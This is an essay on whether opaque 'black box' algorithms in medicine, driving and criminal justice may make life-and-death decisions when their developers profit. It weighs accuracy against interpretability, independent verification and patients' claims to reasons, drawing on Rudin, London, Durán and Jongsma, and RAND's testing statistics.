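# Can opaque algorithms be allowed to make life-and-death decisions when their developers profit from deploying them?

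## What it means for an opaque algorithm to decide who lives

An algorithm is opaque, or a black box, when the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by it cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. Hospitals use such algorithms to read scans, insurers to predict how much care a patient will need, car companies to steer vehicles, and armies to help pick targets. The company that builds a system is its developer and the organisation that uses it is its deployer, though one company can be both. Developers usually earn more as deployers adopt their systems more widely, while other people bear most of the harm from a fatal error. Whether opaque algorithms may make life-and-death decisions under these conditions depends partly on what counts as such a decision and partly on exactly what is hidden.

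### Life-and-death decisions and who makes them

A life-and-death decision is one that foreseeably changes whether an identifiable person or group lives or dies. The word "foreseeably" leaves out freak accidents, such as a music app that distracts a driver. "Identifiable" leaves out thinly spread effects, such as a lending model that makes a region slightly poorer and so slightly less healthy. Refusals and omissions count. An insurer that stops paying for a treatment makes a life-and-death decision if the patient needs it to survive.

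Engineers use a related term, "safety-critical". Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, cite a definition that covers systems whose failure might endanger human life. They object that it counts only failures, since a system can work exactly as its deployer intended and still hurt people. They would call any technology safety-critical if its use poses significant risks to physical or mental wellbeing, which covers much more than life-and-death decisions. They also don't rely on the manufacturer's label, since carmakers tend to class even "hands-free" driving systems as convenience features. Whether a product makes or shapes life-and-death decisions likewise depends on its effects, not on how it is marketed.

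People can delegate life-and-death decisions to software to different degrees. At the low end, the software only advises. For example, it marks suspicious patches on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist examines them and the rest of the image before writing the diagnosis. With more delegation, the software sets a default that people rarely overturn. Suppose an insurer's software predicts that a patient will need seventeen days in a nursing home, and payment stops on the eighteenth day unless a member of staff intervenes. Staff can formally overrule the prediction, but if they almost never do, the software is effectively making the decision.

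In the most extreme cases, the system decides alone. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to Millar and Heppner, the driving software detected her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian and did not brake. Uber had disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo builds into the car. A safety driver was officially supervising the software but was distracted, so it had no human supervision in the seconds before the crash.

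How much people delegate to an algorithm depends on how they use it as well as how it is designed, and can change over time. One cause of such change is automation bias. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022), a review of 56 publications, describes this as the tendency to favour a machine's decision and ignore contrary data or a conflicting human judgement. The review also relays a warning that the risk may be greatest in poor regions, where there may be no local radiologist to veto the result. The same software can advise doctors in a well-staffed hospital and set the default decision in an understaffed one.

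### Complexity and secrecy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) describes two reasons a system can be opaque. The first is complexity, when a model is too complicated for any human to understand, including its makers. The standard example is the deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts to fit examples. The second is secrecy, when the owner keeps the model or its test results confidential.

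COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is the clearest case of secrecy without complexity, though it affects liberty rather than life. It uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin reads its documentation as showing that people could follow it if the company published it. She contrasts it with an interpretable model for the same task, meaning one simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. This model has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Because the rules are visible, people can object to them, for example on the grounds that the first penalises young men for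 their age and sex.

A neural network can be opaque without being secret, because it is so complex. Anyone can download a network whose developer has put all its parameters online and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court, a regulator or a hospital's purchasing contract can end secrecy by requiring disclosure, but no order can make a neural network comprehensible. Commercial systems are often both secret and complex, and the secrecy then keeps outsiders from seeing how much of the complexity the task required. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter, whose proprietary machine-learning model rated the air as good while several other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn what went wrong.

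In medicine, an algorithm can remain opaque even after it is disclosed or simplified. Goisauf and Cano Abadía describe what some ethicists call explanatory opacity, in which a system may find a pattern that predicts disease although current medical knowledge cannot explain why. A doctor could read every line of such a model and still be puzzled, because the missing knowledge is medical.

### Training, single outputs and explanations after the fact

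*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. A model has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how its training data produced its parameters, and inference opacity when they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Training opacity arises because learning is very sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Inference opacity arises mainly from size, since nobody can hold millions of parameters in mind at once. A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. For example, a decision tree with a million branches would be too large for anyone to see why it classified a patient as it did, but a statistician could still work out from the data how each branch got there.

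An X-ray example that Rudin takes from Zech and colleagues shows why it matters to understand both a model's individual outputs and what it has learned overall. Their neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the kind of X-ray machine and is not direct evidence of the state of the lungs. A patient's family would want to know whether that word drove the diagnosis in their case. A hospital with different equipment would want to know what else the network had learned from its training data, because a model that relies on such cues may fail when the cues change.

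Engineers have tried to account for individual outputs with post hoc explanations, which a second method produces afterwards and which only approximate the original model. A saliency map, for example, highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the result. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She shows saliency maps for one photograph in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image influenced the network but not how it used them. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these methods are approximate but still defend them. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. An approximate explanation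 may help a doctor decide when to overrule a model, even if it leaves most of the model's workings unexplained.

### Opacity as a matter of degree

Some models are partly readable, falling between a three-rule list and a large neural network. Rudin mentions lightly constrained models, such as those whose predicted risk must rise whenever a certain measurement rises. Opacity also depends on who is looking and how long they have. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes it as the inability of the person who has to decide to survey the steps of a process in time, and suggests weighing the benefit of the output against the effort of checking it. On that view, driving software may be completely opaque to the person in the driver's seat but fairly transparent to investigators with six months and a full set of logs.

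Neural networks may be a little easier to understand than researchers thought. Many had believed that a typical neuron, one of a network's small computing units, mixes unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis and the 90% figure as rough. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported similar evidence from work at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts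 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This falls well short of explaining a whole decision. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even one remembered fact is spread widely, though over neurons with related meanings. Similarly, a patient who knew what every clerk in an insurance company does would not know why the company refused a claim without also knowing how the clerks' work combined in that case. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, relays the view of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

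*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the past year from the long-term aim of fully understanding models towards monitoring them and tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour. An inquiry into a death would need that kind of tracing, but it requires access to the inside of the model. For a proprietary system, only the developer's employees and people the developer lets in have that access, so better methods for understanding complex models do not by themselves make the system less secret.

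### The argument in four premises

Critics of black boxes tend to raise opacity and profit as separate complaints. The objection is stronger when the two work together, and one can reconstruct it like this:

1. A decision that may kill someone is justified only if there is good reason to believe that the way of making it is safe enough and fair.
2. Where nobody can follow the system, that reason must come from performance evidence or from trust in the system's makers.
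3. The makers profit from deployment, bear only part of the cost of deaths and control much of the evidence.
4. Evidence and trust that rest on makers so placed are not good reason unless someone independent secures them.

It follows that life-and-death decisions by opaque systems are unjustified wherever that independent security is missing.

The first premise requires good reason in advance to expect safety, so a lucky outcome does not satisfy it. Millar and Heppner give the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Even at the height of the pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards, and they would still have thought so if the vaccine had later proved harmless. The premise does not specify how safe is safe enough. It also applies to human surgeons and drivers as much as to machines, so it is not by itself an argument against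 algorithms.

"Performance evidence" in the second premise means tests and records that show how often a system is right or causes harm, without showing how it works. The alternative is trust, which a patient relies on when the doctor says that the manufacturer is reputable. According to Hatherley and colleagues, both information about a system's reliability and reasons for confidence in the company and its engineers can help clinicians justify relying on it. The premise requires only one of the two. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a philosophy paper in Synthese, argues from the case of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trust. That seems right for proteins, because a laboratory with no stake in the software can determine a structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction. A similar check is harder in insurance, because once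 payments have stopped, nobody can observe how the patient would have fared had they continued.

Post hoc explanations or neuron-level inspection could, to some extent, supply a third kind of reason. Opacity comes in degrees, so the second premise applies more strongly to some systems than to others. But a doctor who relies on an explanation needs to know how often explanations of that type are accurate. That again requires performance evidence, which may well come from the same company.

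The third premise is about misaligned incentives, meaning that what benefits the developer differs from what protects the people affected. In discussions of AI, misalignment can also refer to systems that pursue goals of their own, but this premise doesn't depend on the software having goals. Rudin gives the example of the COMPAS score. A prisoner may serve years too long because of a typing error in one of the score's many inputs, while the company that sells it loses nothing, and the company could charge for the score because it was complicated and secret. How far incentives diverge is an empirical question, and the answer varies by industry. A carmaker that expects to pay for every crash has a stronger financial incentive to prevent harm than a software supplier whose contract passes liability to the hospital.

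Most of the dispute will be about the fourth premise, which does not assume that developers lie. Investors want an outside auditor even for companies they believe to be honest, because they can't always tell honest accounts from flattering ones. Developers can similarly choose which roads to test on, which patients to leave out, and which results to publish. An outsider can at least read an interpretable model's rules and try them on other data, but has little beyond the developer's figures to judge a black box. The argument needs both opacity and the profit incentive, because opacity removes the first check and the incentive makes the developer's figures less reliable.

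A defender of the industry can answer that reputation and the threat of lawsuits already keep developers careful. If that is true of some product, it weakens the third premise for that product but doesn't affect the fourth. Even if accuracy is all that matters, as someone else may answer, we can still ask who measured it.

### Conditional and unconditional objections

The objection based on the four premises no longer applies when someone independent secures the evidence. An older, simpler objection holds that opacity alone makes life-and-death decisions by algorithm wrong, however good the system's record and whoever compiled it. Hatherley and colleagues note that some experts have called for an outright ban on black boxes in high-stakes settings. Following Maya Krishnan, they also list three worries behind the unease in medicine. A clinician who cannot see the system's reasons may not be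 justified in accepting its output, may miss hidden discrimination, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

These worries support an unconditional ban less than one might expect, because each comes from a lack of evidence. Good reliability data can justify a clinician in accepting an output. Testers can look for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups of patients, without seeing how the algorithm works. Disagreements between doctor and machine are harder, but a record of which tends to be right in similar cases would help. This leads back to the conditional objection and the question of who supplies the evidence. Opacity also seems too common to be wrong in itself. Crooked Timber observes that human minds are often opaque to one another, and Hatherley and colleagues add that experts' accounts of their own judgements often fail to match the process that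 produced them. The unconditional objection therefore has to rest on something that no amount of evidence provides, most likely the claim that people are owed reasons when a decision may lead to their death.

Rudin proposes a different conditional ban, under which nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The four premises instead concern whether anyone independent vouches for the evidence. A black box with excellent outside testing would meet that standard, but Rudin's proposal would still ban it if an interpretable model were equally accurate.

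Imagine a public health service that trains a neural network to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The service sells nothing and opens its records to outside testers, who find fewer deaths than before and no unfair gaps between groups. The conditional objection does not apply to this service, but under the unconditional one it would still have to switch the network off. Now suppose a company sells hospitals the same network and keeps the test results to itself. Both objections apply to the company, but it could answer the conditional one by opening its records to outside testers.

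## Is it enough that the system is accurate?

Suppose a developer opens its records, and outside testers confirm that its opaque system makes fewer fatal mistakes than the doctors who would otherwise decide. Many people would then see no reason to care how it works. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019, and much of the later debate about medical AI is a response to it.

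A diagnostic system can be highly accurate and still miss every case of a disease. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99% of the time. Testers therefore report two measures separately, and a good system has to do well on both: sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

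### Treatments that nobody can explain

London starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers understand the loads and materials well enough to calculate the result, and others can check the calculation. Medicine is less like engineering than patients might think. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps.

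Theory has also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, reasoning that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London notes that about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of testing fail, although there is a theory of why each should work.

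He next argues that doctors' own judgement can be opaque too. Patients are often older or sicker than the people in trials, so doctors adjust treatments based on experience. They may be unable to say exactly why they made an adjustment, and an equally qualified colleague might have made a different one. A hospital that rejects a black box in favour of a doctor's intuition may therefore be choosing another opaque process that is harder to test.

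London concludes that where medicine lacks good causal knowledge, hospitals should choose between methods by their tested accuracy. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless tests, so anyone who prefers it must identify a benefit that makes up for this. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes and disputes the conclusion that, without such a benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

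London objects only to a blanket preference for simpler models, so there can still be good reasons to choose one in a particular case. He wants developers to test each system on data from varied settings and compare it with current care in trials that follow what happens to patients, rather than asking hospitals to take a developer's accuracy figure on trust. He thinks regulators should then limit the system to the tasks it has passed. Someone who accepts the four-premise argument against black boxes can agree with nearly all of this.

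The comparison with lithium has limits, though. A lithium tablet has the same chemistry everywhere, so doctors can learn a good deal about their patients from a trial in another city. The accuracy of software that reads X-rays depends on the local scanners and patients, which is why it mattered that one network had picked up on the word "portable". Doctors can't explain how lithium works, but they regularly measure its level in each patient's blood, because the dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons. The analogy would be much stronger for hospitals that monitored the results of a black box as closely.

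### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

Both sides of the debate cite a study in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But in the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and the extra care was saving them.

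Caruana and colleagues described the episode as a warning in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have sent asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had made them look low-risk. The researchers preferred more transparent models, even if they were somewhat less accurate, because they could see how much weight asthma carried and correct it.

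London replies that the network made no mistake. It predicted who would die under standard care, and asthmatics did die less often under standard care. A hospital could sensibly use such predictions to find patients whom standard care was failing, but it would be wrong to use them to predict who would die without treatment. London thinks even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous for patients outside intensive care if it had full records of who received which treatment. He concludes that developers should test a system on the exact decision it will make and that hospitals should use it only for that decision.

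That seems right about the network, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have discovered the problem. The researchers found it because they had also trained a readable set of rules on the same data, and any doctor could see that something was wrong with the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because its predictions about those patients were correct. Running it silently alongside the doctors would not have helped either, because they would have kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. A trial would have exposed the problem only if the predictions changed how doctors treated people, and by then some asthmatics would have been sent home.

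Readability let them check the model easily before they put any patient at risk. The check worked because the pattern was plainly absurd, but many patterns are not. London mentions a model in which a negative cocaine test raised a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital. People can read that association without knowing what it means. He also worries that analysts using readable models will be tempted to treat an association as a cause and intervene on it. So reading a model and testing it each catch some errors that the other misses.

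### When a record of success justifies belief

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory, which they call computational reliabilism, of why doctors may believe a system they cannot follow. Under this theory, people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff who can't follow the calculation may still be justified in believing that a dose is correct if the program is reliable.

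Most of the work then goes into showing that it is. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence from earlier research on computer simulations:

- Developers check the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data.
- They vary the model's assumptions to see whether the results hold up.
- They look at the past successes and failures of the methods used to build it.
- They ask experts to assess it.

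Durán and Jongsma consider the experts especially important, partly because a system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

They also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. If the program that produces a post hoc explanation is itself too complicated to follow, the doctor is no better off, and somebody still has to compare the system's outputs with what is wrong with the patients. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone, but a much weaker one against interpretable models, which people can read without a second program.

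In a 2016 study, Wu and Zhang used a neural network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. Few people would conclude that criminality shows in the face. In *From understanding to justifying* (2024), Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues say that such a system needs scientific and social support as well as technical performance, and that no scientific theory connects facial features with crime.

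London could object that aspirin had no theory behind it either. I think the difference is in how the two were tested. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so a difference in recovery is probably due to the drug. A network that matches photographs to labels may be responding to how the photographs were taken, or to which people the police arrest. The 95% figure doesn't rule out either possibility. Like the pneumonia network, the face classifier could be accurate on its data and still be no guide to the decision someone wants to make with it.

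Even a reliable result doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns when a premature baby may develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and are trying to keep the baby safe. The algorithm's reliability justifies believing the warning, but the decision about treatment also depends on which risks are acceptable and what patients are owed besides accuracy.

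### Opaque minds and opaque machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Doctors and judges give reasons for their decisions, but people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Even so, nobody expects a judge to explain a decision in terms of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if ordinary reasons are good enough from people, similar reasons should be good enough from software. For example, a program that predicts car accidents might list the driver's age, experience and number of night-time trips as the most important factors.

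The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, holding that algorithms should be more transparent than human decision-makers. They point to Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. In everyday terms, the flight software "believed" that the plane's nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That account is true but doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. To do that, engineers need to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Engineers can inspect and redesign software far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this greater control brings greater responsibility.

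They add that some networks may make decisions that can't be explained by everyday reasons. A network could identify a dog in a picture using an arithmetical combination of pixel values that people have no word for. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, this may happen less often than they feared.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human explanations also differ from those generated for AI because people who state a reason tend to adjust their later conduct to fit it. A surgeon who refuses to operate because a patient's heart is too weak will feel some pressure to treat the next patient with a weak heart the same way. When a second program generates an explanation for a system's decision, that explanation puts no such pressure on the system.

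A software error can also endanger far more people than one doctor's mistakes, because a faulty update can reach hundreds of hospitals in a day. But as London points out, software is much easier to test than a clinician. A hospital can run a program on ten thousand old cases overnight. These differences justify stricter standards for machines than for people, but much of the added strictness would be extra testing, which London also wants.

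### Does readability cost accuracy?

London's choice between accuracy and readability arises only if the readable model is less accurate, and Rudin calls it a myth that it must be. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no numbers, and its curve isn't based on data. In her experience, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure.

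Her best-known evidence is the three-rule model for predicting rearrest. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS can prove that no other list of rules does better on this measure, and for the data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute. The resulting list was about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false alarms and missed cases, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

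The long questionnaire also makes data-entry errors more likely. Rudin supposes that staff make a typing error in 1% of entries. With 130 entries, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. These errors can make a complicated score less accurate in practice than in theory.

This result doesn't carry over easily to life-and-death decisions. The data were a table of ages, sexes and past offences, and the outcome was rearrest. Much of what leads to an arrest isn't in such a table, so a more complex method may have had little left to find. A chest X-ray contains far more detail that a complex model could use. Also, human experts built COMPAS, so matching or beating it is little evidence of how three rules would fare against a powerful neural network.

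More generally, Rudin argues that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. If this group of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. She presents this as a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields, not as proof that every field has one.

Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods her team tried performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results and correcting mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models turned out to be simple.

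Images are harder, and Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains there. Her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from its training data. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can see which examples it used, but the network still learns what counts as similar.

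Newer systems make it harder to defend the position Rudin took in 2018, when she wrote that she had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) described a study that the company had just published in *Science*. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. A short list of rules cannot carry out that kind of open-ended investigation. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

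However, the cases were simulated. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for the result, and the study counted correct diagnoses rather than lives saved. The system's 33-point lead on emergency cases could shrink on a real ward, but even if it halved, a hospital that rejected the system for being opaque would have to justify many missed diagnoses.

### From a correct diagnosis to a surviving patient

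Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that black boxes may bring large benefits, but they argue that the more accurate system doesn't always save more patients, because doctors have to act on its output for patients to benefit. Research on algorithm aversion shows that people often reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially when they find the program opaque. In an interview study, some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge, and understanding why it had flagged an area could matter more to them than a few points of accuracy.

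A less accurate model could save more patients if doctors act on its alerts more often. In an invented example, 5,000 patients have a fatal condition that doctors can cure if they find it. A black box detects 4,500 of these cases (90%) and a readable model detects 4,300 (86%). If doctors act on every alert, choosing the readable model means 200 more deaths, and London's phrase "lethal prejudice" seems fair. But if doctors dismiss one in ten of the black box's correct alerts and only one in twenty of the readable model's, 4,050 patients are saved with the black box and 4,085 with the readable model.

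Whether doctors behave like this is an empirical question, and training might change how they behave. Patients may not share the doctors' preference. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of citizens' juries, in which groups of laypeople discussed such choices. Participants were less inclined to put explanations before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

Post hoc explanations might let hospitals keep the accuracy of the black box and still help doctors use it well. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, who defended the idea in 2026, explain why saliency maps helped radiologists find lung lesions. Radiologists who saw the maps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how changes to a model's input would affect its output.

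They also report less encouraging results. One team found that explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. In other studies, explanations made people defer more to the machine, or made people and software perform worse together than without explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest countermeasures, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. The mixed results suggest that a hospital should test doctors and software together, with and without explanations, since neither the software's accuracy nor the plausibility of its explanations predicts how well they will perform together.

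### When accuracy falls unnoticed

A system's accuracy can also change after testing. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, points out that developers estimate a system's properties when they design it, but the conditions it works in keep changing. For example, doctors start using new drugs, and the system's true accuracy drifts from the estimate. A physician at a bedside can't rerun the developer's tests and may have to rely on certificates from auditors or regulators.

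A fall in sensitivity is especially hard for a hospital to notice. Staff discover false alarms when they investigate them. But a patient whom the system wrongly clears goes home, and may die months later without anyone connecting the death to the software.

If the 5,000 patients in the earlier comparison were spread evenly over ten hospitals and doctors acted on every alert, the readable model would find 430 of the 500 patients in each hospital. The black box would find 450 in hospitals where it works as advertised, but only 400 where its sensitivity has dropped to 80%.

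| Hospitals where the black box has dropped to 80% | Patients found by the black box | Patients found by the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 4,500 | 4,300 |
| 2 of 10 | 4,400 | 4,300 |
| 4 of 10 | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| 6 of 10 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

The black box loses all of its advantage once 40% of the hospitals are affected. The example favours the readable model by assuming it works equally well at every hospital. Readable models can deteriorate too, but staff who can see the rules are more likely to work out why.

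Much of the harm occurs because nobody notices the drop. If monitoring identified the four affected hospitals, they could switch to the readable model while the other six kept the black box. Together, the ten hospitals would find 4,420 patients, 120 more than if they all used the same model. Local monitoring can therefore be more useful than determining which model is better on average.

### What testing can show about rare deaths

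Testers can measure a sensitivity of 80% or 90% with a few hundred patients, because misses are common. Fatal errors by driving software are much rarer, so a record without any proves little about the software's safety.

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate compatible with a record of no deaths, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Then *rn* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works for patients. If a system kills none of the 3,000 patients who use it, its true death rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 2,000 deaths among two million patients.

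Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

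Even a very good system would probably fail this test. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. If one death occurred, testers would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same conclusion. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

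These figures also depend on the system and its surroundings staying the same. A developer that rewrites its software or moves its testing from Arizona to snowy Minnesota can't simply add the new miles to the old ones. Testers can learn faster from more common events, such as injuries and near misses, but only if those events rise and fall with deaths. A system could avoid many minor collisions and still make a rare type of error that kills people.

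This difficulty is smaller for bridges, because engineers can calculate from the loads and materials that a collapse is very unlikely, without waiting for millions of vehicles to cross. A neural network's opacity largely rules out such a calculation. London is right that medicine often manages without one, but it manages best where failures are frequent enough to measure. If a system's fatal errors are very rare, people who can't inspect its workings may have to deploy it before they know how often those errors occur.

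## What people are owed besides a correct decision

A surgeon wrongs a patient by operating against her will, even if the operation saves her life. So the first premise of the argument against black boxes requires fairness as well as safety. Critics of opaque medical systems say that patients can get a correct answer without getting reasons they can weigh against their own values, a procedure that people competing for a scarce treatment can inspect, a way to contest the result, or honesty about the software. A hospital may be able to provide much of this without making the algorithm transparent.

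### Reasons that patients can weigh

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to live to see her granddaughter, who is due in six months. Her doctor would suggest chemotherapy, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to prolong life. The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of poor health as less than a full year. Its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' own judgement, so the doctor passes this one on, although he can't explain why the algorithm made it.

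Alice can't tell whether the advice suits her. The algorithm may have predicted that she would die within six months even with chemotherapy, in which case she might well choose palliative care. Or it may have predicted that she would live to see the birth but feel too ill for the extra months to be worth much, and she might gladly accept the illness to see the birth.

A doctor who knows a patient's values can still treat her badly. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a doctor who simply tells his patient that he has known her for thirty years and that this option is best for her. He is right, and she has good reason to believe him, but he has made a decision that was hers to make. They fear that black-box algorithms will bring back this kind of paternalism, with a machine's judgement in place of the doctor's.

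A defender of black boxes could answer that the hospital should have asked the algorithm only to predict how long Alice would live with and without chemotherapy, and how ill she would feel. She could then weigh the predictions herself, as patients already do with survival statistics. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that IBM's Watson for Oncology went further and sorted treatments into "recommended", "worth considering" and "not recommended", which involves trading comfort against longer life. But opacity isn't the main problem here, because a simple published formula that ranked treatments by QALYs would also leave out Alice's granddaughter.

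Muralidharan and colleagues themselves doubt that transparency would help much. They imagine a patient who learns that a system recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. He might reject good advice because of an irrelevant detail. They would rather have a second program that offers possible justifications, whether or not these match the first program's calculation. Alice might learn from it that chemotherapy would give her only six more months and make her moderately less comfortable, and she could reply that six months is exactly what she wants.

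Such a program could help patients like Alice, but it could also help a company argue persuasively for whatever its system recommends. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on doctors to check each justification against the medical facts.

### Chan's two exceptions

The philosopher Berman Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that, with one exception, a black box should be used only if a doctor checks its output. He thinks good care requires doctors to be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations. Patients are less likely to deny an upsetting diagnosis if they understand it, and more likely to put up with a treatment's side effects if they understand why they need the treatment.

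Chan allows doctors to use a black box as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker. The software suggests something the doctor had missed, and the doctor confirms it from experience, published studies or other facts about the patient. He also allows black boxes for patients who have little to lose because ordinary medicine has failed, provided they give informed consent under rules like those for experimental treatments. In all other cases, a doctor who can't confirm the software's answer should not rely on it. The doctor might ask a colleague, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient choose.

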